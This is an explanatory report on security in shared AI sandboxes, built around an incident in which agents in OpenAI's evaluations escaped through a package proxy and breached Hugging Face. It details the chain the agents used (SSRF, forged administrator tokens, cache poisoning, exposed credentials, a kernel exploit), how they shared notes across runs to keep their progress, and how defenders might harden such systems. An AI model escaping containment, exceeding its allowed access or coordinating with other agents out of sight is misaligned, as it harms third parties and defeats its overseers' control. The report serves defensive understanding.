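# Security incidents in shared AI development sandboxes: how chained vulnerabilities break isolation, and how execution environments are hardened

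## What runs in a shared AI sandbox and what confines it

A sandbox is an execution environment meant to limit what the code inside it can read, change or contact. AI developers use sandboxes to run unreviewed code, most of which comes from the models they are building. Models have to run code to learn programming, and testing whether they can break into software requires giving them software to attack. Large developers create millions of sandboxes on shared machines, with shared stores of software packages and sometimes shared passwords. Sandboxing is an old technique, but it became prominent in AI in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets (OpenAI, 2026).

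### Why developers run code they cannot trust

Much of the load comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a training algorithm reinforces whatever earned a high score. In a typical coding task, the model receives a bug report and a copy of a software repository, then reads files, runs commands and edits code over many turns, all inside a sandbox. The training system then applies the model's change in a second sandbox, runs the project's tests there and uses the results as the score. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) describes this loop at Amazon, where 122 training runs created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) reports about 3 million sandboxes a day from a single unit of some 160 machines, with a peak of around 380,000 open at once. Capability evaluations work in nearly the same way, except that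 their scores are used to measure the model without changing it.

These sandboxes spend most of their time waiting for the model to generate its next action. In the traces that Yan and colleagues sampled, this waiting took up 74 to 91 percent of a sandbox's lifetime. At DeepSeek, about nine in ten sandboxes used, on average, no more than 5 percent of the processor capacity they had requested. A dedicated machine for each task would therefore sit mostly idle. DeepSeek has instead packed as many as 3,200 containers onto one machine, and most of the security problems in this field start with this kind of sharing.

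Code written by the developer's own model is usually distrusted because the model writes it in response to input that an outsider may have crafted. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* argues that the code therefore deserves no more trust than the input. A developer could filter the code before it runs instead of sandboxing it, but NVIDIA's security testers got around such a filter in a data-analysis library by using functions that trusted libraries had themselves imported. They concluded that filtering is worth having but cannot be the main control.

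Damage doesn't require an outsider, either. Huang and colleagues describe an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) that crashed the operating system when its ordinary text search of a whole file system read a special kernel file. Another agent filled tens of gigabytes of storage by running a command with endless output.

Untrusted code also arrives as data. A hosting platform that opens a user's dataset to show a preview, or loads a user's model file, can execute instructions that the uploader put there. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes an attack that began with a malicious dataset of this sort. These pipelines are worth counting among the places where strangers run programs, because their operators may not think of them that way.

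### The layers, from the inside out

Each command that a model issues during a coding task starts a process, which is a running program with its own memory and a user identity. The kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, disks and network cards, should stop one process from reading another's memory or opening another user's files. Some training systems add little isolation beyond this. The system in *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) gives each task a private view of the file tree instead of a container, which reduces storage to about 100 MB per environment. The private view keeps tasks out of each other's directories but does not by itself restrict network access.

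A container is a group of processes that the kernel gives its own file tree, process list and network address, usually with a cap on processor time and memory. It should stop one task from seeing, altering or starving another of resources on the same machine. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes containers as the most common code sandbox for agents, with the training system starting a fresh one for each episode and destroying it afterwards. The design in *LEGO-RL* (2026) also starts every trial in a fresh sandbox. If a container were reused, the next task would inherit whatever the last one left behind.

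Containers on one machine share a kernel, so a kernel flaw can expose the whole machine. A virtual machine has its own guest kernel, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in it should gain control of only that guest. The hypervisor, the program that divides a physical machine among guests, should stop even a fully compromised guest from touching the host or other guests. A microVM is a minimal virtual machine that starts quickly; the commercial service E2B boots one in under 200 milliseconds, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. A user-space kernel such as gVisor instead handles a container's system calls (its requests to the kernel) so that few of them reach the host. For tenants who run untrusted code, AWS's *Tenant Isolation* recommends a microVM or a user-space kernel, together with strict network rules.

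The host is the machine that runs the sandboxes, and it has its own operating system. Its file permissions and security patches should stop code that has escaped a sandbox from gaining administrator rights, and a well-maintained host stores few valuable credentials.

A cluster orchestrator, in most of these systems Kubernetes, manages the individual machines. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* distinguishes the control plane, which runs the orchestrator's own software, from the worker nodes, which run the tenants' workloads in units called pods. The orchestrator's access rules should stop one workload from creating, changing or inspecting another. Amazon's sandboxes contain no Kubernetes credentials, so code that takes over a sandbox cannot obtain one from inside it.

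The network boundary, or egress control, is the set of rules on which outside systems a workload can contact. It should block contact with anything the task does not require. DeepSeek attaches a filter to each sandbox, which can let a task reach the public index of Python packages but not the JavaScript one. Blocking all network access would be simpler but interferes with the work. Yan and colleagues ran 500 reference solutions, all supposed to be correct, under varying conditions. The verdict changed for 15 of them, including 11 when outbound traffic was denied. A model trained in that setting could lose reward for correct code.

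Developers therefore put supporting services between the sandbox and the outside world, such as package proxies, image registries, web caches and shared storage. Package proxies fetch and cache software for machines without direct internet access. Together, these services should let the sandbox get packages and data without connecting directly to the internet. They help confine the sandbox, but because they have connections of their own, they are also a possible way around that confinement.

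### Shared kernels, services and credentials

Real systems leave out some of these layers. At Amazon, code from the models runs with administrator rights inside containers that share the machine's kernel with other pods. Yan and colleagues explain that giving each sandbox its own microVM would have required either bare-metal machines or nested virtual machines. They state that they do not claim protection against a malicious co-tenant. DeepSeek places its containers inside virtual machines, so a kernel flaw exposes the other containers in the same virtual machine before it exposes the hardware. The stray text search shows the mildest consequence of a shared kernel, which is that a crash takes down every container using it. An attacker who gains control of that kernel can read and alter all of them.

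A shared service connects workloads that have no direct connection to one another. If one sandbox can write to the service and another can read from it, the two can exchange data however well their containers are isolated. If the service has internet access, a sandbox may gain some of that access through it. Reaching a forbidden system through a permitted service is called transitive access, and it does not always require a software flaw. Huang and colleagues found agents using a package proxy for the Go programming language, which was working as designed, to fetch code hosted on GitHub in search of ready-made answers to their tasks.

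When many workloads share a credential, such as a password or token, anyone who extracts it from one sandbox gains the rights of all of them. The service's logs also cannot show which workload acted, and revoking the credential interrupts every workload. The alternative is to give each sandbox its own credential. Amazon adopted this approach after a check showed that an unrelated pod on the cluster could run commands in some sandboxes. Its earlier deployments had blocked those sandboxes' outgoing traffic but required no credential for incoming commands. If one of them had been a grading sandbox, an intruder could have changed the reward.

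### OpenAI's research environment before July 2026

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes a "container-as-a-service" (CaaS) environment used for both training and evaluation. Each run had its own container on top of a virtual machine. Inside the container, the agent had a command shell, Python, a browser and the means to install packages. OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container, with rules that varied by dataset or workload. Some tasks were supposed to run with no internet access or no tools, while others needed limited browsing or package installation.

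Containers installed packages from internal mirrors instead of public registries, chiefly through Artifactory, a JFrog package manager that OpenAI hosted itself. The mirrors reduced direct contact with the outside and made installation more reliable. For some workloads, OpenAI could add WebCache, a service that supplied internet content under centrally enforced controls. OpenAI chose this design because it was concerned about uncontrolled outbound traffic, connections to prohibited destinations, and too little insight into which model had done what on the network. Agents were also supposed to remain isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

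None of this was careless by the field's standards, and DeepSeek's platform also has package mirrors. Artifactory had its own internet access to download packages, and a great many sandboxes could contact it. Many of those workloads also shared an Artifactory credential by design. Keeping a sandbox off the internet therefore depended on the security of Artifactory, a large piece of third-party software. For workloads with WebCache, it also depended on the security of that second intermediary.

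### Vulnerabilities, exploits and their labels

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a system's rules forbid. An exploit is a working method, usually a program or crafted input, that uses the flaw to do something specific, such as run code or read a protected file. Developing an exploit for a known vulnerability can take a lot of work. For example, a bug that overwrites a few bytes of memory may only crash a program until someone finds a way to control the effect of the overwrite.

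A publicly disclosed flaw usually has a CVE number, an identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, so that vendors and defenders know they mean the same flaw. The flaw NVIDIA's testers found in the data-analysis library PandasAI is CVE-2024-12366. Many entries also have a severity score, most often on the zero-to-ten scale of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which reflects how easily an attacker can use the flaw and how much harm follows. Each score covers a single flaw, but OpenAI warns in its technical report that agents can combine weaknesses into routes that nobody notices when assessing each weakness separately. A modest score is therefore weak evidence that a flaw poses little risk in a shared environment.

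A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the vendor, so no patch exists when somebody exploits it. A known vulnerability is already public and remains exploitable wherever the patch is missing. Zero-days receive CVE numbers later, so a CVE number alone doesn't show which kind an attacker used. OpenAI's environment had both kinds. A flaw in Artifactory was a zero-day that only later became CVE-2026-66384, while CVE-2026-53362, a Linux kernel flaw, was already public when one of OpenAI's machines was still running an affected version. Prompt patching would have fixed the kernel flaw, but a defender has to rely on some other layer to stop a zero-day.

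### ExploitGym and the case for testing without safeguards

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. Its 898 tasks come from real flaws: 520 in ordinary applications and libraries, 185 in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the vulnerable source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but by default it does not receive the patch, which would reveal the cause. It then has to make the target run code with privileges that the agent should not have.

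An agent proves success by capturing a "flag", a secret value that the test system generates and stores where only such privileged code can read it. A second AI system then reviews the agent's work, and Wang and colleagues count the capture only if the agent used the intended flaw and not an easier one nearby. Within the two-hour limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, of which 120 counted, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226, of which 157 counted. Those runs had standard defences such as memory randomisation switched off. With the defences on, 21 of GPT-5.5's successes and 45 of Mythos Preview's still worked. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may have no solution, and OpenAI found that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the tasks.

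Developers normally run deployed models behind classifiers, which are automated filters that block dangerous cyber requests. These filters must be off to measure what a model can do. When Wang and colleagues restored OpenAI's default filters for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked the agent before its first action in 88.2 percent of cases, and in the remainder it made no progress towards an exploit. A score of zero under those conditions reflects the filters rather than what the model could do for someone who had evaded them, which OpenAI needs to know to decide how strong the filters must be. Even without classifiers, a model may refuse because of its training, as GPT-5.4 did 36 times.

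The most capable models therefore work on attack problems with the fewest restraints, and the sandbox has to compensate. In each kernel task, the agent's process runs in a small sandbox inside a virtual machine, and the agent must break out by exploiting the kernel. GPT-5.5 did so in 22 tasks, including eight with the kernel's standard defences enabled. An attack on the environment that hosts the evaluation would differ only in its target.

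## How separate flaws combine into an escape

An agent that breaks out of its container is still inside the developer's network. OpenAI's agents needed further weaknesses, in systems that several organisations ran, to reach Hugging Face's servers. Security engineers call such a sequence a vulnerability chain, in which each flaw gives the access needed to exploit the next.

### A chain as a path through an access graph

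An access graph is a map of the permissions an attacker could acquire. Each point is a set of permissions, such as "can run code in one sandbox" or "can administer the package proxy", and each arrow is a way to get from one set to another. Many arrows are software flaws, but an arrow can also be a password somebody left on a public web page, an account with more rights than its job requires, or a function that works as designed. An escape is any path from the sandbox to a point that the sandbox should have kept out of reach.

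In simplified form, the path to Hugging Face had six steps. A flaw in the package proxy let the agents send requests to the internet. A poorly protected application on Modal, a cloud computing service, gave them a machine outside OpenAI. Access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally published let them upload data. One flaw in Hugging Face's dataset processing returned files from the processing machine, and another let them run commands there. Finally, an account with excessive rights gave them access to several of Hugging Face's clusters.

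A severity rating for a single flaw can mislead. The file-reading flaw exposed credentials for Hugging Face's production systems and the source code of the program that processed datasets. A reviewer might still reasonably have called it moderate, because it could not change anything or run a command. The harm came from what Hugging Face kept on that machine, which a reviewer looking only at the flaw would not see.

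Ratings can also mislead about what an attacker needs at the start. In June, OpenAI's agents became administrators of Artifactory, the package proxy, through a flaw in how it renewed access tokens. They needed a valid credential first, which would have stopped most outsiders, but many of OpenAI's sandboxes already shared one. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites later release notes in which JFrog warned of a similar condition, that several of the flaws combine into a critical attack only if the operator allows anonymous access, which is off by default. OpenAI's installation evidently allowed some anonymous access, because OpenAI mentions parts of the proxy's cache that anyone on the network could read without logging in.

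Removing one arrow from the graph may not be enough, because several paths can lead to the same point. On 9 July an agent gained root access (full administrator rights) in the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to contact the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network rules blocked the attempt, and the agent then got out through the proxy. Other agents had reached the internet through the proxy on 8 July, before the first root access that OpenAI records. A stronger virtual machine would therefore have closed one path but left the one through the proxy open.

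### The July 2026 campaign in order

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The time when Hugging Face cut the agents off comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's own reconstruction. Server-side request forgery (SSRF), in the first row, is a flaw that lets a caller choose where a server sends requests.

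| Date (2026, UTC) | Event | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents first reach the internet through the proxy, by SSRF | Proxy flaw; OpenAI does not say whether it was a zero-day |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the proxy | Zero-day, used with a shared credential |
| 4–6 July | The proxy fails under the agents' activity; OpenAI rebuilds it | Defenders' action |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt proxy | Zero-day |
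| 9 July | Agents take over an application on Modal | Poorly protected application |
| 10 July | Agents find 14 working Hugging Face user tokens | Exposed credentials |
| 11 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers | Flaws in Hugging Face's own service |
| 13 July | Agents take over the proxy again | Zero-day |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents' network access | Defenders' action |
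| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker | Disclosure |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert | Detection |
| 19 July | Agents gain root on a machine in OpenAI's cluster | Known flaw |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly identifies its own models as the attacker | Disclosure |

The kind of link determines what the defender could have done. Patching could not have stopped the zero-days in Artifactory, but it would have removed the kernel flaw used on 19 July, for which the agents downloaded and adapted a public exploit. Exposed credentials work even if the software that accepts them has no flaw, so instead of patching, somebody has to notice that they are public and revoke them.

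Exposed credentials were also more common in this campaign than the table suggests. According to The Hacker News, OpenAI counted four accounts, on four outside services, that its models entered using such credentials. The models used one account as a relay and staging area and another to store data, and only read from the other two. The agents later took production credentials from Hugging Face's machines, but nobody had published those, and the agents could reach them only after earlier links in the chain had worked.

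The Hugging Face flaws are harder to classify. OpenAI says its agents discovered them, which suggests that Hugging Face did not know about them. If so, they meet the definition of a zero-day. But Hugging Face runs the affected service itself, so no customer was waiting for a vendor's patch. Hugging Face reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it closed the flaws as part of its response.

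noze argues that the chain turned on identities more than on code. It singles out the account with excessive rights, to which a configuration error had given administrator powers across several clusters, and considers that single mistake more valuable to the attacker at that moment than all the zero-days. This is a fair account of how a breach of one service became a breach of many. However, the agents could not have used the account without first running code on a Hugging Face machine. Each link on a path is necessary unless there is a way around it, so a better question for a defender is which link would have been cheapest to remove. On that question noze has a strong case, because an operator can correct an account's rights in advance and cannot patch a flaw that nobody has found.

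#### Why accounts of the incident give different dates

Published accounts give different start dates for the attack because they rely on different logs. OpenAI records internet access from the rebuilt proxy at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, while Hugging Face's recovered record starts at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, about 26 hours later. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's explanation that, during its response, the company retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside machine they had used as a launchpad and matched them with its own platform's logs. Anything the agents did before they reached that machine would be missing from the recovered record.

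The timeline in Fortune (2026) starts on 9 July because it follows Hugging Face's dates. In a post of 28 July, Willison (2026) dates the start of the attack to "Thursday 8th", although that Thursday was the 9th. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. These dates are compatible if the agents escaped on 8 July, the recovered record begins on 9 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

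A smaller conflict concerns when code first ran on the Modal application. OpenAI puts it at 08:30 UTC on 9 July, but noze, citing Hugging Face, reports commands running there with root privileges from 04:01. The earlier time is probably more accurate, because Hugging Face had logs from the machine.

Some coverage also merges the flaws in the proxy. OpenAI's report distinguishes three: the token-renewal flaw of 26 June, which the company blocked during the rebuild and reported to JFrog on 6 July; one that gave internet access from 8 July; and one that let agents run code on the proxy on 13 July. The Hacker News, writing in July before the full report appeared, described a single zero-day. SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026) describes two takeovers of the proxy and attributes the Hugging Face attack to the second. If OpenAI's times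 are correct, that cannot be right, because agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server more than 40 hours before the second takeover.

Willison counts eight CVEs that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI staff with reporting, but this does not show that the agents used all eight. Not every flaw in OpenAI's report was used to reach Hugging Face, either. OpenAI treats the kernel flaw and the zero-day CVE-2026-66384 as part of a separate attack on its own infrastructure.

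The evidence for the table's early rows is thinner than for the later ones. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, investigate the incident, but it limited their review to the week of the attack, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The entries for May and June therefore rely on OpenAI's own account. For 9–13 July, Hugging Face's record provides a partial check.

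### How much protection three layers give

Defence in depth means using several independent controls for one objective, so that one failure does not defeat it. The expected benefit is that the probability of every control failing is the product of their individual failure probabilities. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose an attacker has to get through three layers, and each attempt at a layer has a 1 percent chance of success. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, getting through one layer takes 1/p attempts on average. To see why, let E be that average. The attacker always makes a first attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails and leaves them where they started, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. At 1 percent, one layer takes an average of 100 attempts.

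Now suppose that any failure sends the attacker back to the beginning. An attempt succeeds only if it gets through all three layers in a row, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, so the attacker needs about 1,000,000 attempts on average. An attacker who keeps each gain needs an average of about 100 attempts at each of the three layers, or 300 in total.

| Layers, each beaten in 1% of attempts | Attacker restarts after every failure | Attacker keeps each gain |
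|---|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 1,000,000 | 300 |
| Four independent layers | 100,000,000 | 400 |
| Three layers, two of which fall to the same flaw | 10,000 | 200 |

A fourth layer multiplies the first attacker's work by 100 but adds only a third to the second attacker's. Against an attacker who keeps their progress, one very strong layer protects better than several mediocre ones. If the defender improved one layer so that it failed in only 0.01 percent of attempts, that attacker's average would rise from 300 attempts to 10,200.

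#### Shared notes

Giving every task a fresh sandbox should force an attacker to start over each time. OpenAI's agents avoided starting over by leaving notes for one another in the package proxy, which lasted longer than the individual sandboxes. According to SC Media, agents running different models and taking different evaluations could all read the notes.

The notes let agents reuse credentials and techniques from earlier runs. The agent that found the 14 Hugging Face tokens posted them there, and agents in later evaluations could use them. After one agent made a Hugging Face server return its files, agents in separate evaluations repeated the technique. A GPT-5.6 agent read protected data with a production credential it had found in the notes.

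Later agents also benefited from earlier breaches without anyone deliberately passing anything on. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the proxy's cache. They used it to regain administrator access, so they did not need to repeat the takeover of 13 July.

#### Parallel runs

Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports that the METR and Redwood investigation found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Running many agents at once saves time even if they share nothing. If 1,200 agents each make one attempt per round and restart after every failure, a million attempts take about 833 rounds.

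If the same 1,200 agents share their progress, they need about three rounds. The chance that all of them fail at a layer they attack together is 0.99^1,200, or about six in a million. Once one agent succeeds, it can tell the others, and they all start the next round from the new position. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) describes the same effect in the real campaign, where agents working together reached goals they could not have reached individually.

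The intrusion recorded by Hugging Face looks like a search of this kind. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) replays 17,613 recovered actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune. noze's daily breakdown lists 1,135 actions on 10 July, when the agents were still looking for a way in, and 7,677 on 11 July, when they found it. Many failures are normal for an attacker who can keep trying, so a high failure rate alone is weak evidence that a defence is holding.

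#### One service behind two layers

Multiplying the odds also requires that the layers fail independently. The chance of beating layers A and B is the chance of beating A times the chance of beating B once A has fallen. If the layers have nothing in common, the chance of beating B stays at 1 percent, and the chance of beating both is one in 10,000. If both depend on the same service, an attacker who controls that service has beaten both, and the chance is one in 100.

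OpenAI had two such layers, one meant to keep agents off the open internet and one meant to keep them apart from each other, and the package proxy sat behind both. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls this a classic failure of isolation, in which separate agents could all reach one networked component. The real setup was weaker than the illustration because the agents could exchange notes without an exploit. In May they used the shared credential, so any agent that thought of it had a close to 100 percent chance of getting past the second layer.

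#### Making the attacker start again

OpenAI concludes that each security objective needs several independent controls, so that agents "must simultaneously circumvent the full suite of security controls". An attacker who needs a million attempts is one who has to beat all the controls at once. The agents of July 2026 beat them one after another and kept the access they gained, so adding more controls of the same quality would have slowed them only in proportion to the number added. For each added control to multiply the number of attempts needed, the defender also has to remove the access an attacker has already gained.

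Detection can do that if it ends the attack. Suppose that each failed attempt carries a 1 percent chance that the defender notices, stops all the runs and removes everything the attacker has gained. The attacker then has about an even chance of beating each layer before being caught, and about a one in eight chance of beating all three. If the defender catches 10 percent of failed attempts, the chance of beating all three drops to about one in 1,300. The layers are no stronger, but the attacker can make fewer attempts before being caught. An alert that nobody acts on doesn't limit those attempts, so it doesn't reduce the chance of escape.

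OpenAI removed access that the agents had gained once, when it rebuilt the proxy on 5 and 6 July. It revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the flaw they had used. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents were on the internet again through a different flaw. Later that day they also set up a new place for their notes. The agents that set it up ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier notes and internet access were available. Rebuilding a server does not remove what a model has learned, and OpenAI thinks that its models' experience of improvised communication in training probably made the idea easier to find again.

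## The package proxy and the network boundary

The server that OpenAI rebuilt on 5 and 6 July supplied software packages to sandboxes that were not supposed to have internet access. Agents got out of the sandboxes through it both before and after the rebuild, because it could make connections that they could not.

### Why an offline sandbox needs a package server

Most programs depend on other people's code. A Python repository usually contains the project's own source and a list of the libraries it needs, and those libraries have dependencies of their own. The project's tests won't run until the right versions are installed. A developer can install them in the container image in advance, but this covers only what the task's author foresaw. The model may switch to a different library halfway through the task, or need a debugging tool that isn't in the image.

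A caching proxy covers these cases. For each outside registry, such as the public index of Python packages, the operator sets up a stand-in repository on the proxy. When a sandbox requests a package, the proxy returns its stored copy if it has one. If not, it downloads the package from the registry, stores it and passes it on. Thousands of sandboxes tend to request the same few libraries, so the proxy can answer most requests from storage. The arrangement is safe as long as the sandbox can choose only which package it gets, while the operator controls where the package comes from.

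The proxy is also the most exposed service inside the boundary. Every sandbox must be able to reach it, and it has the internet connection that the sandboxes lack. It processes files written by strangers, in many formats, and stores packages that other machines will later run. Artifactory, the product OpenAI used, also manages users, issues access tokens, accepts uploads and runs scripts that administrators install. A sandbox needs none of those functions to install a library, but they all run on the server it has to contact.

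JFrog's public security advisories list 20 Artifactory flaws for the four years from December 2021 to January 2026, and 43 for the month from 27 July to 28 August 2026. Most of the new entries affect more than one release branch, so the software probably did not get worse that summer, when more people were looking for flaws and AI models were also being used to find them.

An operator could not have known about the individual flaws of July 2026, but similar flaws had appeared before. JFrog's list includes a 2022 flaw that involved reading package data unsafely, a 2024 token flaw that turned ordinary users into administrators, and another 2024 flaw that allowed false content to be planted in the cache. This history is a reason to design the network on the assumption that the proxy will be compromised again.

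It is less clear how hard the proxy was to break. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) places the compromise within roughly the first half hour of the test, and notes that the agents could not have studied Artifactory's code in training because it is closed source. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) puts the whole chain of events at 3 million GPU-hours. Both figures could be right, since the first covers a single test and the second totals the work of many agents. OpenAI describes a failed attempt to get out through Artifactory on 8 May and the first success on 26 May, so the search took at least 18 days.

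### How permitted services extend a sandbox's reach

An allowlist is a list of the only destinations that a workload may contact. People who write one usually ask what data could leave through each destination. GitLab argues that they should also ask what each destination can contact, because an allowlist "hands your AI workload the reach of any destination it can take over".

If a sandbox can make the systems it contacts act on its behalf, it can also reach every system they may contact, and so on along the chain. Suppose the sandbox's allowlist contains only the package proxy, but the proxy may contact any address. The sandbox can then reach the whole internet. If the operator limits the proxy to five registries, the sandbox can reach only six systems, the proxy and those registries. But if one of the registries runs programs for its users and gives those programs open internet access,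 the sandbox can reach the whole internet again.

A similar incident occurred at OpenAI on 26 May through WebCache, the service that supplied internet content to some workloads. The agents had found access tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed, and WebCache forwarded their write requests to Hugging Face as well as their read requests. Hugging Face lets users host small applications. Within an hour of their first upload, the agents were running an application there that forwarded requests to other sites, and they used it to send a search to Google. OpenAI mentions no software flaw in this episode and has no evidence connecting it to the July breach.

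Patching could not have prevented that, because every service worked as designed. A web cache that only fetched pages, and refused to upload data or pass on login tokens, would have stopped it at the first upload. GitLab's phrase about taking over a destination is slightly too narrow, because being able to give a destination instructions is enough.

### The flaws in Artifactory

The agents also used real flaws in Artifactory. The table lists the flaws OpenAI describes, with the matching JFrog advisories identified so far.

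| First used (2026) | Kind of flaw | JFrog's advisory | Severity | Fixed in (recent branches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | SSRF | Not identified | – | – |
| 26 June | Forged token accepted | CVE-2026-65616, according to GitLab | High (8.8) | 7.146.27 |
| 8 July | SSRF through a different flaw | Not identified | – | – |
| 9 July | Trusted image replaced in the cache | CVE-2026-66384, according to OpenAI | Medium (5.3) | 7.146.35, 7.161.16 |
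| 13 July | Unsafe deserialization | Probably CVE-2026-65617 | High | 7.146.34, 7.161.15 |

The gaps come from details the companies have not disclosed. *Before the Hugging Face Breach*, a news article published after JFrog's first advisories, reports that neither company had confirmed which of the published flaws the agents used or which version of Artifactory OpenAI was running. OpenAI's August report gives a CVE number for only one of the Artifactory flaws.

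The number of CVEs credited to OpenAI doesn't settle the matter either. Willison's count of eight came from the release notes for version 7.161.15, while JFrog's advisory page lists nine flaws fixed in that version. At least one flaw that OpenAI researchers reported, CVE-2026-65618, is not among the nine, because JFrog had fixed it in an earlier version. MITRE's record *CVE-2026-65921* credits an OpenAI researcher with finding a flaw that let users write files outside the intended folder. OpenAI's account of the incident describes no such flaw in Artifactory, and researchers investigating a breach can find flaws that the intruder never used.

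#### Requests to addresses the caller chose

A package proxy has an SSRF flaw when it does not check that the address it is about to contact belongs to the registry the operator configured. This mistake is easy to make because, in several package formats, the registry's index lists where to download each file, so the proxy has to follow some addresses that the operator did not enter.

Each format has its own code for this, and any of that code can omit the check. On 27 July JFrog published four SSRF flaws. One was in general address handling, and the other three were in the code for Ansible and Terraform, which configure servers, and Cargo, Rust's package manager. Two more followed on 25 August, in the code for Apple-platform packages and source-code repositories.

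INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65925* (2026), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that read access to a Cargo repository was enough to make Artifactory request an unintended address and return the response. Sandboxes are meant to have such access. The entry gives the flaw a severity score of 6.5 out of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65618* (2026) gives the same score to a flaw in which a missing address check could also expose internal services and stored responses.

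From 26 May, Artifactory relayed requests from OpenAI's agents to the internet. On 12 June, it also relayed one of their requests to its own internal interface and returned the response. Relaying requests to internal interfaces is a risk because many internal services trust any request that comes from the same machine.

OpenAI says the flaw that reopened internet access on 8 July was previously unknown and separate from the earlier ones. As with the earlier flaws, Artifactory's fetching functions made requests that the sandbox could not make itself. OpenAI gives no CVE number, and any of several SSRF entries on JFrog's list could describe it.

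JFrog fixes flaws of this type by validating the address in the software, and operators get the fix by upgrading. Operators can also set up a firewall that blocks the proxy from contacting anything except its registries. This works even against flaws that JFrog doesn't yet know about.

#### An administrator token issued against a forged one

An access token is a digital statement of who the holder is and what they may do, with a cryptographic signature to show that the server issued it. Tokens expire, so servers offer a refresh function that replaces an old token with a new one. That function must verify the old token's signature and give the new token no additional rights.

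On 26 June Artifactory's older refresh function accepted a forged token with an invalid signature and issued a properly signed administrator token in return. The missing signature check was serious because, as GitLab explains, the server reads the holder's rights from the token itself instead of looking them up. Without that check, a caller can claim any rights.

Within about 20 minutes the agents had created two administrator accounts. Three days later they were running commands on the server through a scripting function meant for administrators. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), a slide OpenAI presented at the Black Hat security conference showed an agent expressing surprise that a "reader is ADMIN".

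JFrog's fix makes the refresh function check the signature. The company's list also includes CVE-2026-42016, in which Artifactory checked a token's signature and issuer but not the rights listed in it. A server needs to check both the signature and the rights, and it is safer to look up the rights in its own records than to read them from the token.

GitLab presents the token flaw and SSRF as two parts of the July escape, although OpenAI had already blocked the token flaw by then.

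#### A trusted image replaced in the cache

Artifactory also stores container images, the packaged file systems from which containers start. On 9 July, agents began attacking this store to make their assigned target, a container in a security test, start from an image they had prepared. This would have let them run commands inside the target and complete the task.

Artifactory interpreted the same request one way when determining where to store the image and another way when determining where to download it from, and it did not check that the two interpretations agreed. It therefore fetched an image that the agents controlled and stored it under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any workload downloaded or ran the false image.

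JFrog fixed the flaw later than the others, in a batch published on 12 August. Operators can also protect the machines that receive images by having them request each image by a hash of its contents instead of by name. If the contents differ, the hash won't match and the machine can refuse to run the image.

CVE-2026-66384 has a score of only 5.3 because the attack needs an ordinary account and some preparation, leaks no data and interrupts no service, according to the *CVE-2026-66384* page on the Czech security site Viry.cz. But it does allow complete alteration of data, which is most of what an attacker could want from a server whose purpose is to give other machines code to run. The US cybersecurity agency CISA evidently did not go by the score, since it added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel,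 and JFrog Artifactory flaws*). Viry.cz gives 10 September as the deadline for fixing it.

CISA added CVE-2026-53362, the Linux kernel flaw that OpenAI's agents used on 19 July, to the catalogue in the same update. Those are the two CVE numbers in OpenAI's report, so the report may well have been CISA's evidence of exploitation.

#### Package data that ran as code

Programs often save their internal objects as data and later rebuild them. The rebuilding step is called deserialization. In some formats, the data specifies which kinds of object the program builds, and building certain objects runs code. A program that deserializes a file from an untrusted source in such a format lets the file's author run commands.

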